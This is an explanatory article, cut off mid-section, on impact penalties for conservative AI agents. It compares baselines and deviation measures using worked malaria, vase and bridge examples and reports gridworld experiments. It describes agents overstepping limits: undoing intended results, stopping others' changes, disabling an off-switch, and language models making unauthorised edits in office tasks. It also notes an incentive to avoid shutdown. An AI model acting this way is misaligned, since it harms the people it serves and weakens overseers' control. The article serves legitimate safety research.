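# Requests for large changes to the world: separating intended impact from side effects

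## Conservative agents and the difficulty with large requests

A conservative agent is an artificial agent designed to avoid changing more of the world than its task requires. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and responds to the worry that a machine pursuing one goal hard may damage other things in the process. Most research on such agents uses small tasks, like carrying a box across a room, where nearly everything except the box should stay as it was. But some tasks, such as ending a disease, building a railway or winning a market, are themselves large changes to the world. For these tasks, a conservative agent needs a way to distinguish the requested change from all other changes.

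The principal is the person or body that gives the agent its task, and the intended effect is the change the principal asked for. Intended effects have downstream consequences. For example, when a disease ends, fewer people die and the population grows. A side effect is a change that the principal did not request and would not accept as part of the request. A downstream consequence can also be a side effect, if the principal finds it unacceptable.

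### The impact penalty

Researchers mostly describe conservative agents in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, a number reflecting how well the step served the task. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

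A designer who wants caution subtracts a second number from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this total at time step t:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term, r, is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The state s′ is the baseline against which the actual state is compared. A common choice is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the actual state and the baseline as a number. The penalty strength λ, which some authors write as μ or β, is the amount of task reward subtracted per unit of deviation. Everything after the minus sign is the impact penalty.

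When λ is zero, the agent ignores its impact. If λ is high enough, no reward outweighs the penalty for any deviation, so the agent does best by doing nothing. Between those extremes, a change is worth making when the reward it brings exceeds λ times the deviation it adds. The formula has no term for harm, so a cured patient and a smashed window both count in d as differences from the baseline.

### Why a designer would want one

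*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can think of every such harm beforehand. An agent that maximises a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain.

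The list of side effects a designer must rule out gets longer as the agent gains new abilities. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) considered the goal "cure this person's cancer", which a powerful machine could satisfy by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. A designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" must then rule out imprisoning people, and after that, depriving them of happiness or the sense that they are free.

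Amodei's group and Krakovna's both connect this with an older difficulty in AI, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which a programmer writes one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer therefore has to add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, which means almost M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties.

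Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by formalising a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. The designer of a conservative agent would similarly like to replace an endless list with one general term. But the logicians' solution does not simply carry over, because their default describes what actions do, while the designer needs to influence which actions the agent takes.

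Any measure of how much an agent has changed the world depends on which properties are counted, a complication that carries over from the philosophical debate. Jerry Fodor defined every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator was running, so turning the refrigerator on or off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The claim that most things stay the same is therefore true only under a sensible choice of properties.

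Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a general penalty on side effects to succeed where a list fails. Side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for painters and cleaners alike), and they tend to be bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that people have partly arranged to suit themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a third reason in *Low impact*, a page on Arbital. He suggests that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training, while "avoid the bad effects" requires the machine to know what is bad. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) also hope that low impact might be an easier target than the full range of human values, but nobody has yet produced the simple core that Yudkowsky describes.

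This problem already arises in present-day systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. The models handled 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and for each task the researchers had listed the changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change outside that list. In a typical case, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model also comments on a linked internal ticket. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the share was 12.8%. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first, but even when the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The figures cover any unauthorised change, whether or not it did harm.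 The method also requires researchers to list the authorised changes, which is feasible for an email but much less feasible for a public health campaign.

### From a philosophical report to a family of penalties

Armstrong and Levinstein set out the basic form in 2015, a utility function for the task minus λ times a measure of impact. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. One of their measures used millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If the probabilities of these values are nearly the same whether the AI is on or off, the AI cannot have had a large effect on the world. They also capped the task utility but not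 the penalty, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited impact. Their report contains definitions and thought experiments but no working system.

A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented the idea to machine-learning researchers as an "impact regularizer". A regularizer is a mathematical term that restrains what a system learns. Amodei and colleagues also mentioned setting a fixed impact budget and learning the penalty from many tasks instead of writing it by hand.

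Working versions followed between 2018 and 2020. Krakovna and colleagues separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure, so that researchers could vary each independently. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states of the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli supplied the term "conservative" and a different measure in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They gave the agent auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue, and penalised any change in how well it could achieve those goals from its current state, which is called its attainable utility.

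This measure is meant to guard against the designer's own mistakes. A designer who sees an agent misbehave can correct the reward, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the factory's expensive equipment. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which goal that is. Turner and colleagues ran their experiments in a gridworld, a small board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. Randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent careful, and in one case five sufficed.

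*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the last paper in the series, replaced the penalty with an extra reward for staying able to carry out possible future tasks. Its conclusion about large requests is the most ambitious of the group, because the incentive to avoid side effects is supposed to hold whether or not the current task requires irreversible actions.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed this work in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They judged the first results promising for some types of side effect but found that important challenges remained. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises the literature as penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the subtraction and the reference action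 but replaces the measure of change with a rate of harm, so its users must first define harm. Developers of language models may state the aim in words, without a number. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described models that fill in the details of a vague instruction "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

### Eggs, vases and a cure for cancer

The researchers who proposed these penalties knew that tasks require change. Krakovna and colleagues open their discussion with two cases: an agent that has to get from point A to point B quickly, with a vase on the shortest path, and an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking an egg are both irreversible, but the agent can walk around the vase by taking slightly longer, whereas it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against making the starting state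 unreachable would forbid the omelette however much the principal wanted it. A penalty is more flexible, and Krakovna and colleagues expect its weight, λ, to separate the two cases. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase but be smaller than the large reward for the omelette.

Suppose the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 1 unit of reward, the omelette is worth 50, and the breakage in each case counts as 10 units of deviation. The agent breaks the vase if λ is below 0.1 and refuses to cook if λ is above 5. It does what the principal wants in both cases if λ is anywhere in between, which is a comfortable range.

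The range exists because breaking the eggs brings far more reward per unit of change than breaking the vase does. Whether the principal asked for the change does not affect the calculation. If the vase blocked the only route to a destination worth 50, the agent would break it as readily as it breaks eggs. It also helps that breaking the eggs is a necessary means to the reward, so the reward offsets the penalty for breaking them.

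A cure for cancer lacks that feature. In an example from Arbital, someone asks a powerful AI to cure cancer with minimum impact, where impact is the expected distance between the resulting world and the baseline, the world in which the AI does nothing. After the cure, patients notice that they are well, death rates fall, hospitals lose income, and the world's population grows larger than it would otherwise have been. All of this counts as impact, and most of it is either the reason for wanting a cure or something any sensible person would accept with it. But a reward for cured cancers does not depend on these later changes the way an omelette depends on broken eggs. An agent could in principle deliver the cure and then hold the death statistics where they were. This is an example of offsetting, which means acting to cancel earlier effects so that the world returns towards the baseline.

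Exempting every consequence of completing the task from the penalty would also exempt harmful side effects. In Arbital's example, the request is to paint all cars pink. The owners should be free to notice the new colour, so the agent should not be penalised when they do. But suppose the paint consists of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. Their spread is also a consequence of the painting, so the exemption would cover it. People can easily distinguish the owners' surprise from the machines' spread, but they do so by judging one acceptable and the other bad, and the penalty was attractive because it seemed to spare the designer that judgement.

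Armstrong and Levinstein conceded the point in their original report. People want low negative impact, they wrote, and the report aimed at low impact overall only because nobody can define the negative impacts in advance. Their example of a large request is deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser needed to deflect it, because saving the planet is a very large deviation from what would otherwise happen.

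The difficulty of a task is separate from the size of the change it makes. Naiff and Goel discuss another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. This is far beyond current technology, but the intended change is small. "Do nothing else" has a fairly clear meaning in this case, but a much less clear one when the request is to end a disease, because that alters thousands of lives and each of those alters others.

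### Four plans for ending malaria

Suppose a health authority, the principal, asks an agent to end malaria in one district, and the agent can choose among four plans. The numbers are invented, and a "unit" is a common measure for changes of different kinds.

| Plan | Task reward | Intended effect with its welcome consequences | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nets and medicine | 90 | 50 | 5 |
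| Self-spreading organism | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Cure and cancel | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Under the first plan, the agent does nothing and malaria continues. Under the second, the agent distributes bed nets and medicine. The 50 units are the end of the disease and the results the authority hopes will follow, such as lower death rates and a growing population. The 5 units are the incidental disturbance that any such campaign causes.

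The third plan releases an engineered organism that spreads by itself. It does slightly better at the task than nets and medicine and brings the same 50 units of wanted change. It also causes 60 units of other change, all of which come from the same organism that ends the malaria.

The cure and cancel plan ends malaria as thoroughly as the nets do and earns the same 90. The agent then pushes deaths and population most of the way back to the levels they would have had if malaria had continued. Only 10 units of the intended effect and its welcome consequences remain, along with 10 units of other change.

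The authority wants nets and medicine, and it can say so at once because it treats the last two columns differently, welcoming the 50 and tolerating the 5. But the general formula uses a single term, d, for both columns.

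## Choosing a comparison that does not reward undoing the result

The designer has to choose a baseline before using the formula to score any of the four malaria plans. This choice matters more for a large request than for a small one, because the principal usually wants a large task done for its consequences. Some baselines reward the agent for cancelling those consequences, as in the cure and cancel plan.

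### Three baselines

Most designers choose among three baselines, which Krakovna and colleagues compared. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. Inaction from the start is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. Inaction from the previous step, or the stepwise baseline, is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing in that step.

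Suppose the malaria agent is three years into its campaign. The starting state is the district on the campaign's first day. Inaction from the start is the district as it would be now if the agent had never acted, with malaria still spreading and people's lives changed in other ways. The stepwise baseline is the district as it would be now if the agent had done everything except its latest action.

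Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise baseline, pointed out that each choice of baseline depends on an assumption about the world. The starting state makes sense if people have already arranged things to suit themselves. Inaction from the start makes sense if the processes already under way will lead to a good outcome. The stepwise baseline makes sense if people keep adjusting to what the agent does. A health authority that asks for the end of malaria evidently doesn't think the first two assumptions hold for malaria.

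Using the starting state as the comparison has another problem, because the world also changes without the agent. If a charity is building a school in the district, the finished school will count as a deviation from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping the builders. An agent interferes when it keeps its penalty low by preventing changes that others would have made. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a formal test for this, which removes the task reward. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any course of action then scores better than the default one, such as doing nothing.

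Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes this incentive, because the school appears in that baseline too. But it creates an incentive for offsetting, since the baseline also contains the malaria deaths the agent has prevented. The stepwise baseline removes both incentives. Once malaria has ended, the next baseline is a district without malaria, so pushing the death rate back up would be penalized as a new change.

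However, the simplest stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Krakovna's July 2020 forum post on the trade-offs between baselines gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is in the air and still intact. By the time it hits the ground, it would break anyway, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the agent is not penalized for it.

Designers deal with this by adding inaction rollouts. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what will happen if it takes the action and then does nothing more, and what will happen if it does nothing from the start. The penalty depends on the difference between the two predicted futures. The vase breaks only in the first. The self-spreading organism also needs inaction rollouts, because releasing it is a small act and almost all of its 110 units of change come later.

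Turner and colleagues calculated how much leaving out rollouts can change the penalty. In their example, an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments (a reward one step later is worth 0.4% less), disabling the switch at once gives this goal a value of 250. Waiting one step gives it a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second step. Without a rollout, the penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1. With a rollout that continues past the deadline, the comparison is between an active agent and one that is off, so the difference is close to 250. In their tests, the version without rollouts disabled the switch at the standard penalty strength, and the version with rollouts did not.

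### The vase and the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues built two small gridworlds, each with a conveyor belt, to test whether these incentives show up in trained agents. In the Vase world, the belt is carrying a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves plenty of time afterwards. In the Sushi world, the belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, and the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as fast without stepping onto the belt and removing the dish.

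The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For every pairing of a baseline with a deviation measure, they tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that produced the best behaviour. A pairing therefore failed only if none of the eight values worked. A score of 1 means the agent did what the designers wanted, and 0 means it put the vase back or took the sushi.

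In the Vase world, the baseline of inaction from the start failed. With most deviation measures, the agent lifted the vase off the belt, collected its reward of 50, and then put the vase back to be smashed. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase adds a small penalty at every step. With no penalty the agent scored 0.98, so the penalty caused the breakage. The starting-state and stepwise baselines both worked well.

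A few measures avoided the problem even when the baseline was inaction from the start. They penalized only losses that the agent could never reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty, and the agent had nothing to gain by putting the vase back. But such a measure also does not penalize any reversible mess that the agent leaves behind. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes has to use the stepwise baseline.

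In the Sushi world, the starting state failed as a baseline. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent took the diner's food and scored 0, because the diner eating it would have irreversibly changed the world from its starting state. A cruder measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline, did no harm here, but only because its penalty had no influence on the agent's choices. The agent could not restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Inaction from the start and the stepwise baseline both scored nearly perfectly.

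Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their gridworlds. Their agent put a rescued vase back when the comparison was inaction from the start, and it blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the comparison was the starting state. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, it did neither. These worlds were tiny, and the planning agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which nobody has for a district. But the experiments do show that the incentives come from the comparison itself and don't require an especially clever agent.

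### The malaria plans when every change counts

The malaria example shows the same effect in numbers. Suppose the penalty covers every change, wanted or not, and rollouts capture the delayed effects.

| Plan | Task reward | Deviation, inaction from the start | Deviation, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nets and medicine | 90 | 55 | 55 |
| Self-spreading organism | 100 | 110 | 110 |
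| Cure and cancel | 90 | 20 | 100 |

When the comparison is inaction from the start, the organism scores 100 − 110λ and cure and cancel scores 90 − 20λ. The organism scores higher when λ is below 0.11. From 0.11 to 4.5 the agent cures malaria and then cancels the benefits, and above 4.5 it does nothing. Nets and medicine scores 90 − 55λ, which is lower than cure and cancel at every λ above zero, because the two plans earn the same reward but the nets leave more of the benefit in place. Raising λ to discourage the cancelling would increase cure and cancel's lead over both the organism and nets and medicine.

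The stepwise baseline counts each change when it happens and does not subtract it if the change is later reversed. Under cure and cancel, the cure now adds 55 units of impact and the cancelling adds another 45, of which 40 come from reversing wanted changes and 5 from additional disturbance. The plan's score falls to 90 − 100λ, and nets and medicine scores highest when λ is between 0.18 and 1.64. Below that range the agent releases the organism, and above it the agent does nothing.

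This is a large improvement because the top of the range is nine times the bottom, but the agent is still penalized for the 50 units that the authority wants.

### When undoing is the right thing to do

For a while, researchers regarded the stepwise baseline as the best choice. In 2020, Krakovna and co-authors argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that it removes the incentive for desirable offsetting as well as the harmful kind. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door is offsetting, because it cancels the effect of the agent's earlier action, but anyone would want the agent to do it.

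The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door after opening it. The rollout at the moment of opening predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, and letting it happen adds no further penalty. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the comparison is with a house where the vase is intact, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

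Krakovna's forum post has a more alarming version. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default, and braking would probably count as a new deviation. A malaria campaign would involve many similar situations. For example, an agent that digs channels to drain standing water ought to fence them or fill them in later, but the stepwise baseline gives it no credit for doing so.

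Whether offsetting is good depends on which effect the agent cancels. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas keeping the vase on the conveyor belt intact was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and her co-authors proposed going back to a comparison with inaction from the start, which allows all offsetting, and letting the task reward protect the purpose. The designer would reward the agent for every state in which the task remains done, instead of once on completion. In the Vase world, the reward would be 1 whenever the vase is intact and 0 otherwise, so the agent would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Flo, who summarised the forum post for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that this seems the natural way to write a reward when finishing the task does not end the episode.

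For malaria, rewarding the agent for every malaria-free day isn't enough. Cure and cancel never brings the disease back, so the agent would collect its full reward while holding deaths and population near their old levels. The authority would also have to reward the consequences, for example by giving a bonus to any plan that leaves deaths and population free to change. Nets and medicine then beats cure and cancel if the bonus is greater than 35λ, or 17.5 when λ is 0.5. This approach can work only if the authority can say beforehand which consequences it cares about.

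Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers can do this for any but simple tasks. They also raised three objections to paying for states in which the task stays done:

- Such a state can still contain bad side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it pursue that state and ignore the damage. In the malaria example, the organism earns the bonus as well.
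- Many tasks have no distinct finished state and bring in reward bit by bit. A malaria campaign that lowers the number of cases year after year is closer to this than to lifting a vase off a belt.
- An agent that goes on earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The last of these seems the most serious for a large task, because the principal may want the result to last for decades and would then be rewarding the agent for that whole time.

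### Attempts to allow only the wanted kind

Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph instead, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly causes. The designer marks the goal state and looks up its causal children, the states it directly causes. The agent may not interfere with those children, but it may offset anything else. In the shopping example, the vase breaks because the door is open, not because the agent reached the shop, so the agent may prevent the break.

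For malaria, the goal state is a district without the disease, and the falling death rate is one of its children in the graph. That rules out the cure and cancel plan. If the agent otherwise compares its plans with inaction from the start, the nets and medicine plan wins for λ between 0.18 and 1.64, the same range as with the stepwise baseline. The agent also still has a reason to fill in its drainage channels. The graph correctly treats the organism's spread as an effect of the agent's method, not of the absence of malaria, so the agent would be allowed to contain it.

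The proposal has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. It works only for tasks with a goal state, and the paper leaves open how to extend it to others. Someone also has to supply the graph, which for a whole district is a research programme in itself. And the rule protects harmful consequences of the goal along with good ones. If the larger population begins to run short of clean water, the shortage is a consequence of ending malaria, and a strict reading would forbid the agent to relieve it. Lindner and colleagues called offsetting an unsolved problem and asked for a new baseline.

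Krakovna's forum post also describes a hybrid baseline that uses inaction from the start but restarts the comparison whenever the agent receives a task reward. Before the reward, the agent can benefit from closing doors and filling in channels. After it, the baseline is a world in which the task is done, so cancelling the cure would count as a new deviation. The hybrid still needs rollouts at each restart, and it assumes that rewards are rare. If the authority rewarded the agent for each case prevented, the baseline would reset almost continually and behave much like the stepwise one.

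Naiff and Goel later suggested a compromise in which the agent plans a stretch of τ steps and compares the whole stretch with doing nothing for equally long. It can then undo temporary effects within the stretch, such as an open door, but it has no reason to reverse what it did long before. They consider older changes more dangerous to reverse because other people may have made decisions that rely on them. Families in a malaria-free district, for example, might have taken out loans or moved house because malaria was gone. Choosing τ is difficult because unwanted offsetting can still happen within the window, and the comparison misses any harm that appears after it.

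*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proves that the total of its penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. At each step the agent is penalized for moving further from the baseline and credited for moving closer, so the penalties and credits in between cancel out. This handles the door example well. But if the baseline is inaction from the start, the cure-and-cancel plan ends 20 units away and the nets-and-medicine plan ends 55 units away, so the credit still rewards the cancelling.

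None of these proposals has replaced the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three options and again chooses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it doesn't penalize the agent twice for the same action or penalize inaction.

### What doing nothing means

All the baselines except the starting state depend on an idea of inaction, and inaction is not always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats then incurs no penalty, because the result is compared with a crash. They would prefer a baseline such as "keep following the road", but they could not say how to define one for every task. Lindner and colleagues think designers have to solve this before using such penalties for tasks that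 need continuous control.

Rollouts have a related defect because they assume the agent stops after its next action. Lindner and colleagues compare this to an agent that may jump but cannot plan its landing. A malaria agent that gives patients the first dose of a three-day treatment would be penalized for the predicted effects of leaving them half-treated, even though it intends to return the next day. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout should follow the agent's actual plan.

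Chance complicates the choice of comparison. In an appendix to the future-tasks paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the others. Its actions must therefore be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average. In a simulation, the researchers can replay the same random events, but they don't know how to do this in the real world. Lindner and colleagues would rather compare probabilities that average over outside chance, because in a chaotic world a single imagined history soon differs from the real one in countless details, so every action appears to have an enormous impact. As of 2021, they knew of no penalty that used such averages.

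Other agents and people complicate the comparison too. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each of which will take over if the other fails. Each can reason that the task would be completed without it, so its own impact is close to zero. Two malaria agents could therefore release the organism without either being penalized. A commenter on the forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* raised a similar worry about the stepwise comparison. If the agent is not penalized for what people do in response to its actions, it has an incentive to get people to act for it, for instance by persuading local officials to release the organism.

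### A baseline that already contains the result

A designer could also replace inaction as the baseline with the world that the principal hopes for. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) considers a baseline with no cancer and no terrible side effects. The malaria equivalent is a district with all 50 units of wanted change and no other change. Nets and medicine is 5 units away from that baseline. Doing nothing is 50 units away, and so is cure and cancel, which falls 40 units short and adds 10 units of other change. The organism is 60 units away.

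Nets and medicine now scores best at every λ above 0.18, because doing nothing is penalized as well. No other baseline does as well on this example. This one works because the authority has already described the 50 units it wants, and for a real district that description would have to cover deaths, births, incomes and much else.

Armstrong's own concern was that the agent may be unable to get close to such a world. An agent can always match an inaction baseline by doing nothing, but nobody can be sure that it can produce a world without cancer and without serious side effects. If it can't, it has to choose among imperfect outcomes, and it may choose one that people would hate. In his example, the AI takes control of everyone's brain. This adds a few deviations, such as metal in people's heads, but lets the AI direct human behaviour so that everything else matches the baseline.

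## Choosing what counts as a change

The malaria tables assumed a number for each plan's deviation. A real agent has to compute that number with a deviation measure, and researchers have proposed four main kinds. A good way to test each kind is to see how it scores a cured disease or a new bridge, since people ask for both.

### Distance between descriptions

The most direct approach is to describe both worlds and measure how much the descriptions differ. No two worlds match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein treat two worlds as the same if every variable on a chosen list has the same value in both, a step called coarse-graining. Their list includes millions or billions of unrelated quantities because an AI that was gathering power would presumably disturb some of them. It has to leave out anything tied too closely to the AI being on, such as the AI's own electricity use, but it could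 include the electricity use of the whole county.

Let X be the event that the AI is switched on, ¬X the event that it is not, and V one complete set of values for the variables. The measure is the largest gap in probability for any V:

d = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Suppose the list has a single entry, whether malaria deaths in the district are high or low. The chance that deaths are low is 5% without the agent and 95% with it. The gap is 0.9 out of a possible 1. Building a bridge would score about as high if the list included traffic across the river.

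Taken literally, the formula can miss a large impact when the list is long. If the designer adds a thousand coin flips that the agent doesn't affect, the probability spreads over so many combinations that each one is very unlikely. The largest gap then falls almost to zero, although the agent affects deaths as much as before. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for softer versions of the maximum. Adding up the gaps over all combinations and halving the total would restore the 0.9, but this measure can't exceed 1 either. Once the agent has almost certainly changed the death rate, further changes to crops or wildlife add very little, so nets and medicine would score nearly as high as the self-spreading organism.

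They also considered judging impact by how hard it is to detect. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had little impact. For an AI, the test would be how much data from a later date, perhaps fifty years on, an ideal observer would need before the evidence favoured one answer by ten to one. If the AI had ended malaria, the district's death register would probably be enough.

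### The way back to the baseline

Another option is to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The unreachability of the baseline s′ from the actual state s is then

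d = 1 − R(s; s′)

When γ is 0.99, the deviation is about 0.10 if the baseline is ten steps away and 1 if the agent can never reach it. When γ is exactly 1, only irreversible changes count.

A bridge that takes 200 steps to demolish would score 0.87 if the description ignores any changes that construction made to the riverbed. Ending malaria would score 1 on any reasonably detailed description, because even an agent that brought the parasite back could not recreate the particular infections and deaths it had prevented.

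Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a gridworld called Box. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal with a reward of 50, and each move subtracts 1. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could push it back later. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement on either path. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both, and the agent takes the shorter one. It scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as an agent with no penalty, and none of the eight penalty strengths raised its score.

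The same thing happens with the malaria plans. Every plan except doing nothing has a deviation of 1, so releasing the organism scores 100 − λ, while the nets-and-medicine and cure-and-cancel plans both score 90 − λ. The agent releases the organism at any λ below 100, does nothing above that, and never chooses the nets. Once a task requires a single irreversible act, this measure penalizes careful and reckless plans equally.

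### Counting lost options

Relative reachability asks how many other states the agent can no longer reach:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. In the Box world, pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right. Agents using this measure took the longer path and scored nearly perfectly with every baseline.

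It does distinguish small losses from large ones, though unevenly. A room with four vases, each intact or broken, has 16 possible states. If nothing can mend a vase and γ is 1, breaking one removes the 8 states in which that vase is intact, for a deviation of 0.5. Each further vase broken adds half as much to the deviation as the one before, so breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking all four gives 0.94.

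This is a problem for large requests. If wiping out the parasite is irreversible, it may make half of the possible states unreachable, and the penalty for any later damage would then be half what it would have been at the start. The agent is penalized less for side effects because it did what the principal wanted. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback, but they left this to future work.

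The formula counts only losses. Making the far bank easier to reach adds nothing to a bridge's score, which comes from what the bridge rules out, such as tall ships sailing upstream. A cure's score includes the loss of every state that contains the disease, even though the principal wanted that loss.

Attainable utility replaces states with auxiliary goals:

d = (1/|G|) · Σ |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

G is the set of auxiliary goals, and V_g is the most reward the agent could collect for goal g from a given state. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one goal per state, where only losses count. Turner and colleagues divide the total change by the total the agent could attain if it did nothing, so that the units of the goals don't matter. Suppose an agent could attain 10, 20 and 30 on three goals if it did nothing, and 14, 18 and 30 after building a bridge. The changes add up to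 6 out of 60, so the deviation is 0.1.

Two thirds of that comes from a gain. Turner and colleagues count gains so that an agent can't avoid being switched off without a penalty, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can discourage desirable changes more than counting only losses does. The whole purpose of a bridge, for example, is a gain in the ability to cross the river.

The score for a cure depends on the auxiliary goals and on what the agent could already do. If the agent could have ended malaria at any time, ending it now hardly changes how well the agent could do at the goal "no malaria". But it makes the agent better able to achieve goals that need healthy workers and less able to achieve any that need the parasite.

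| Measure | Cured disease | New bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between descriptions | Near the maximum if the list includes deaths | Near the maximum if the list includes traffic |
| Unreachability | The maximum | High, or the maximum if building leaves a permanent trace |
| Relative reachability | Every state with the disease counts as lost | Only the options it closes off |
| Attainable utility | The agent's gains and losses on its auxiliary goals | Easier crossing counts as well as blocked ships |

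These numbers are hard to compute. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that such measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, which it can't fully do in an open-ended setting. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati kept the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scores, such as ratings from smaller models, and tried the modified penalty on language-model agents.

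### When every act changes the weather

A lorry delivering bed nets moves the air around it, and because weather is chaotic, that is enough to change storms and harvests some months later. If the measure includes storms and harvests, and the baseline is a single imagined history, any plan that involves acting will deviate from that baseline by close to the maximum amount.

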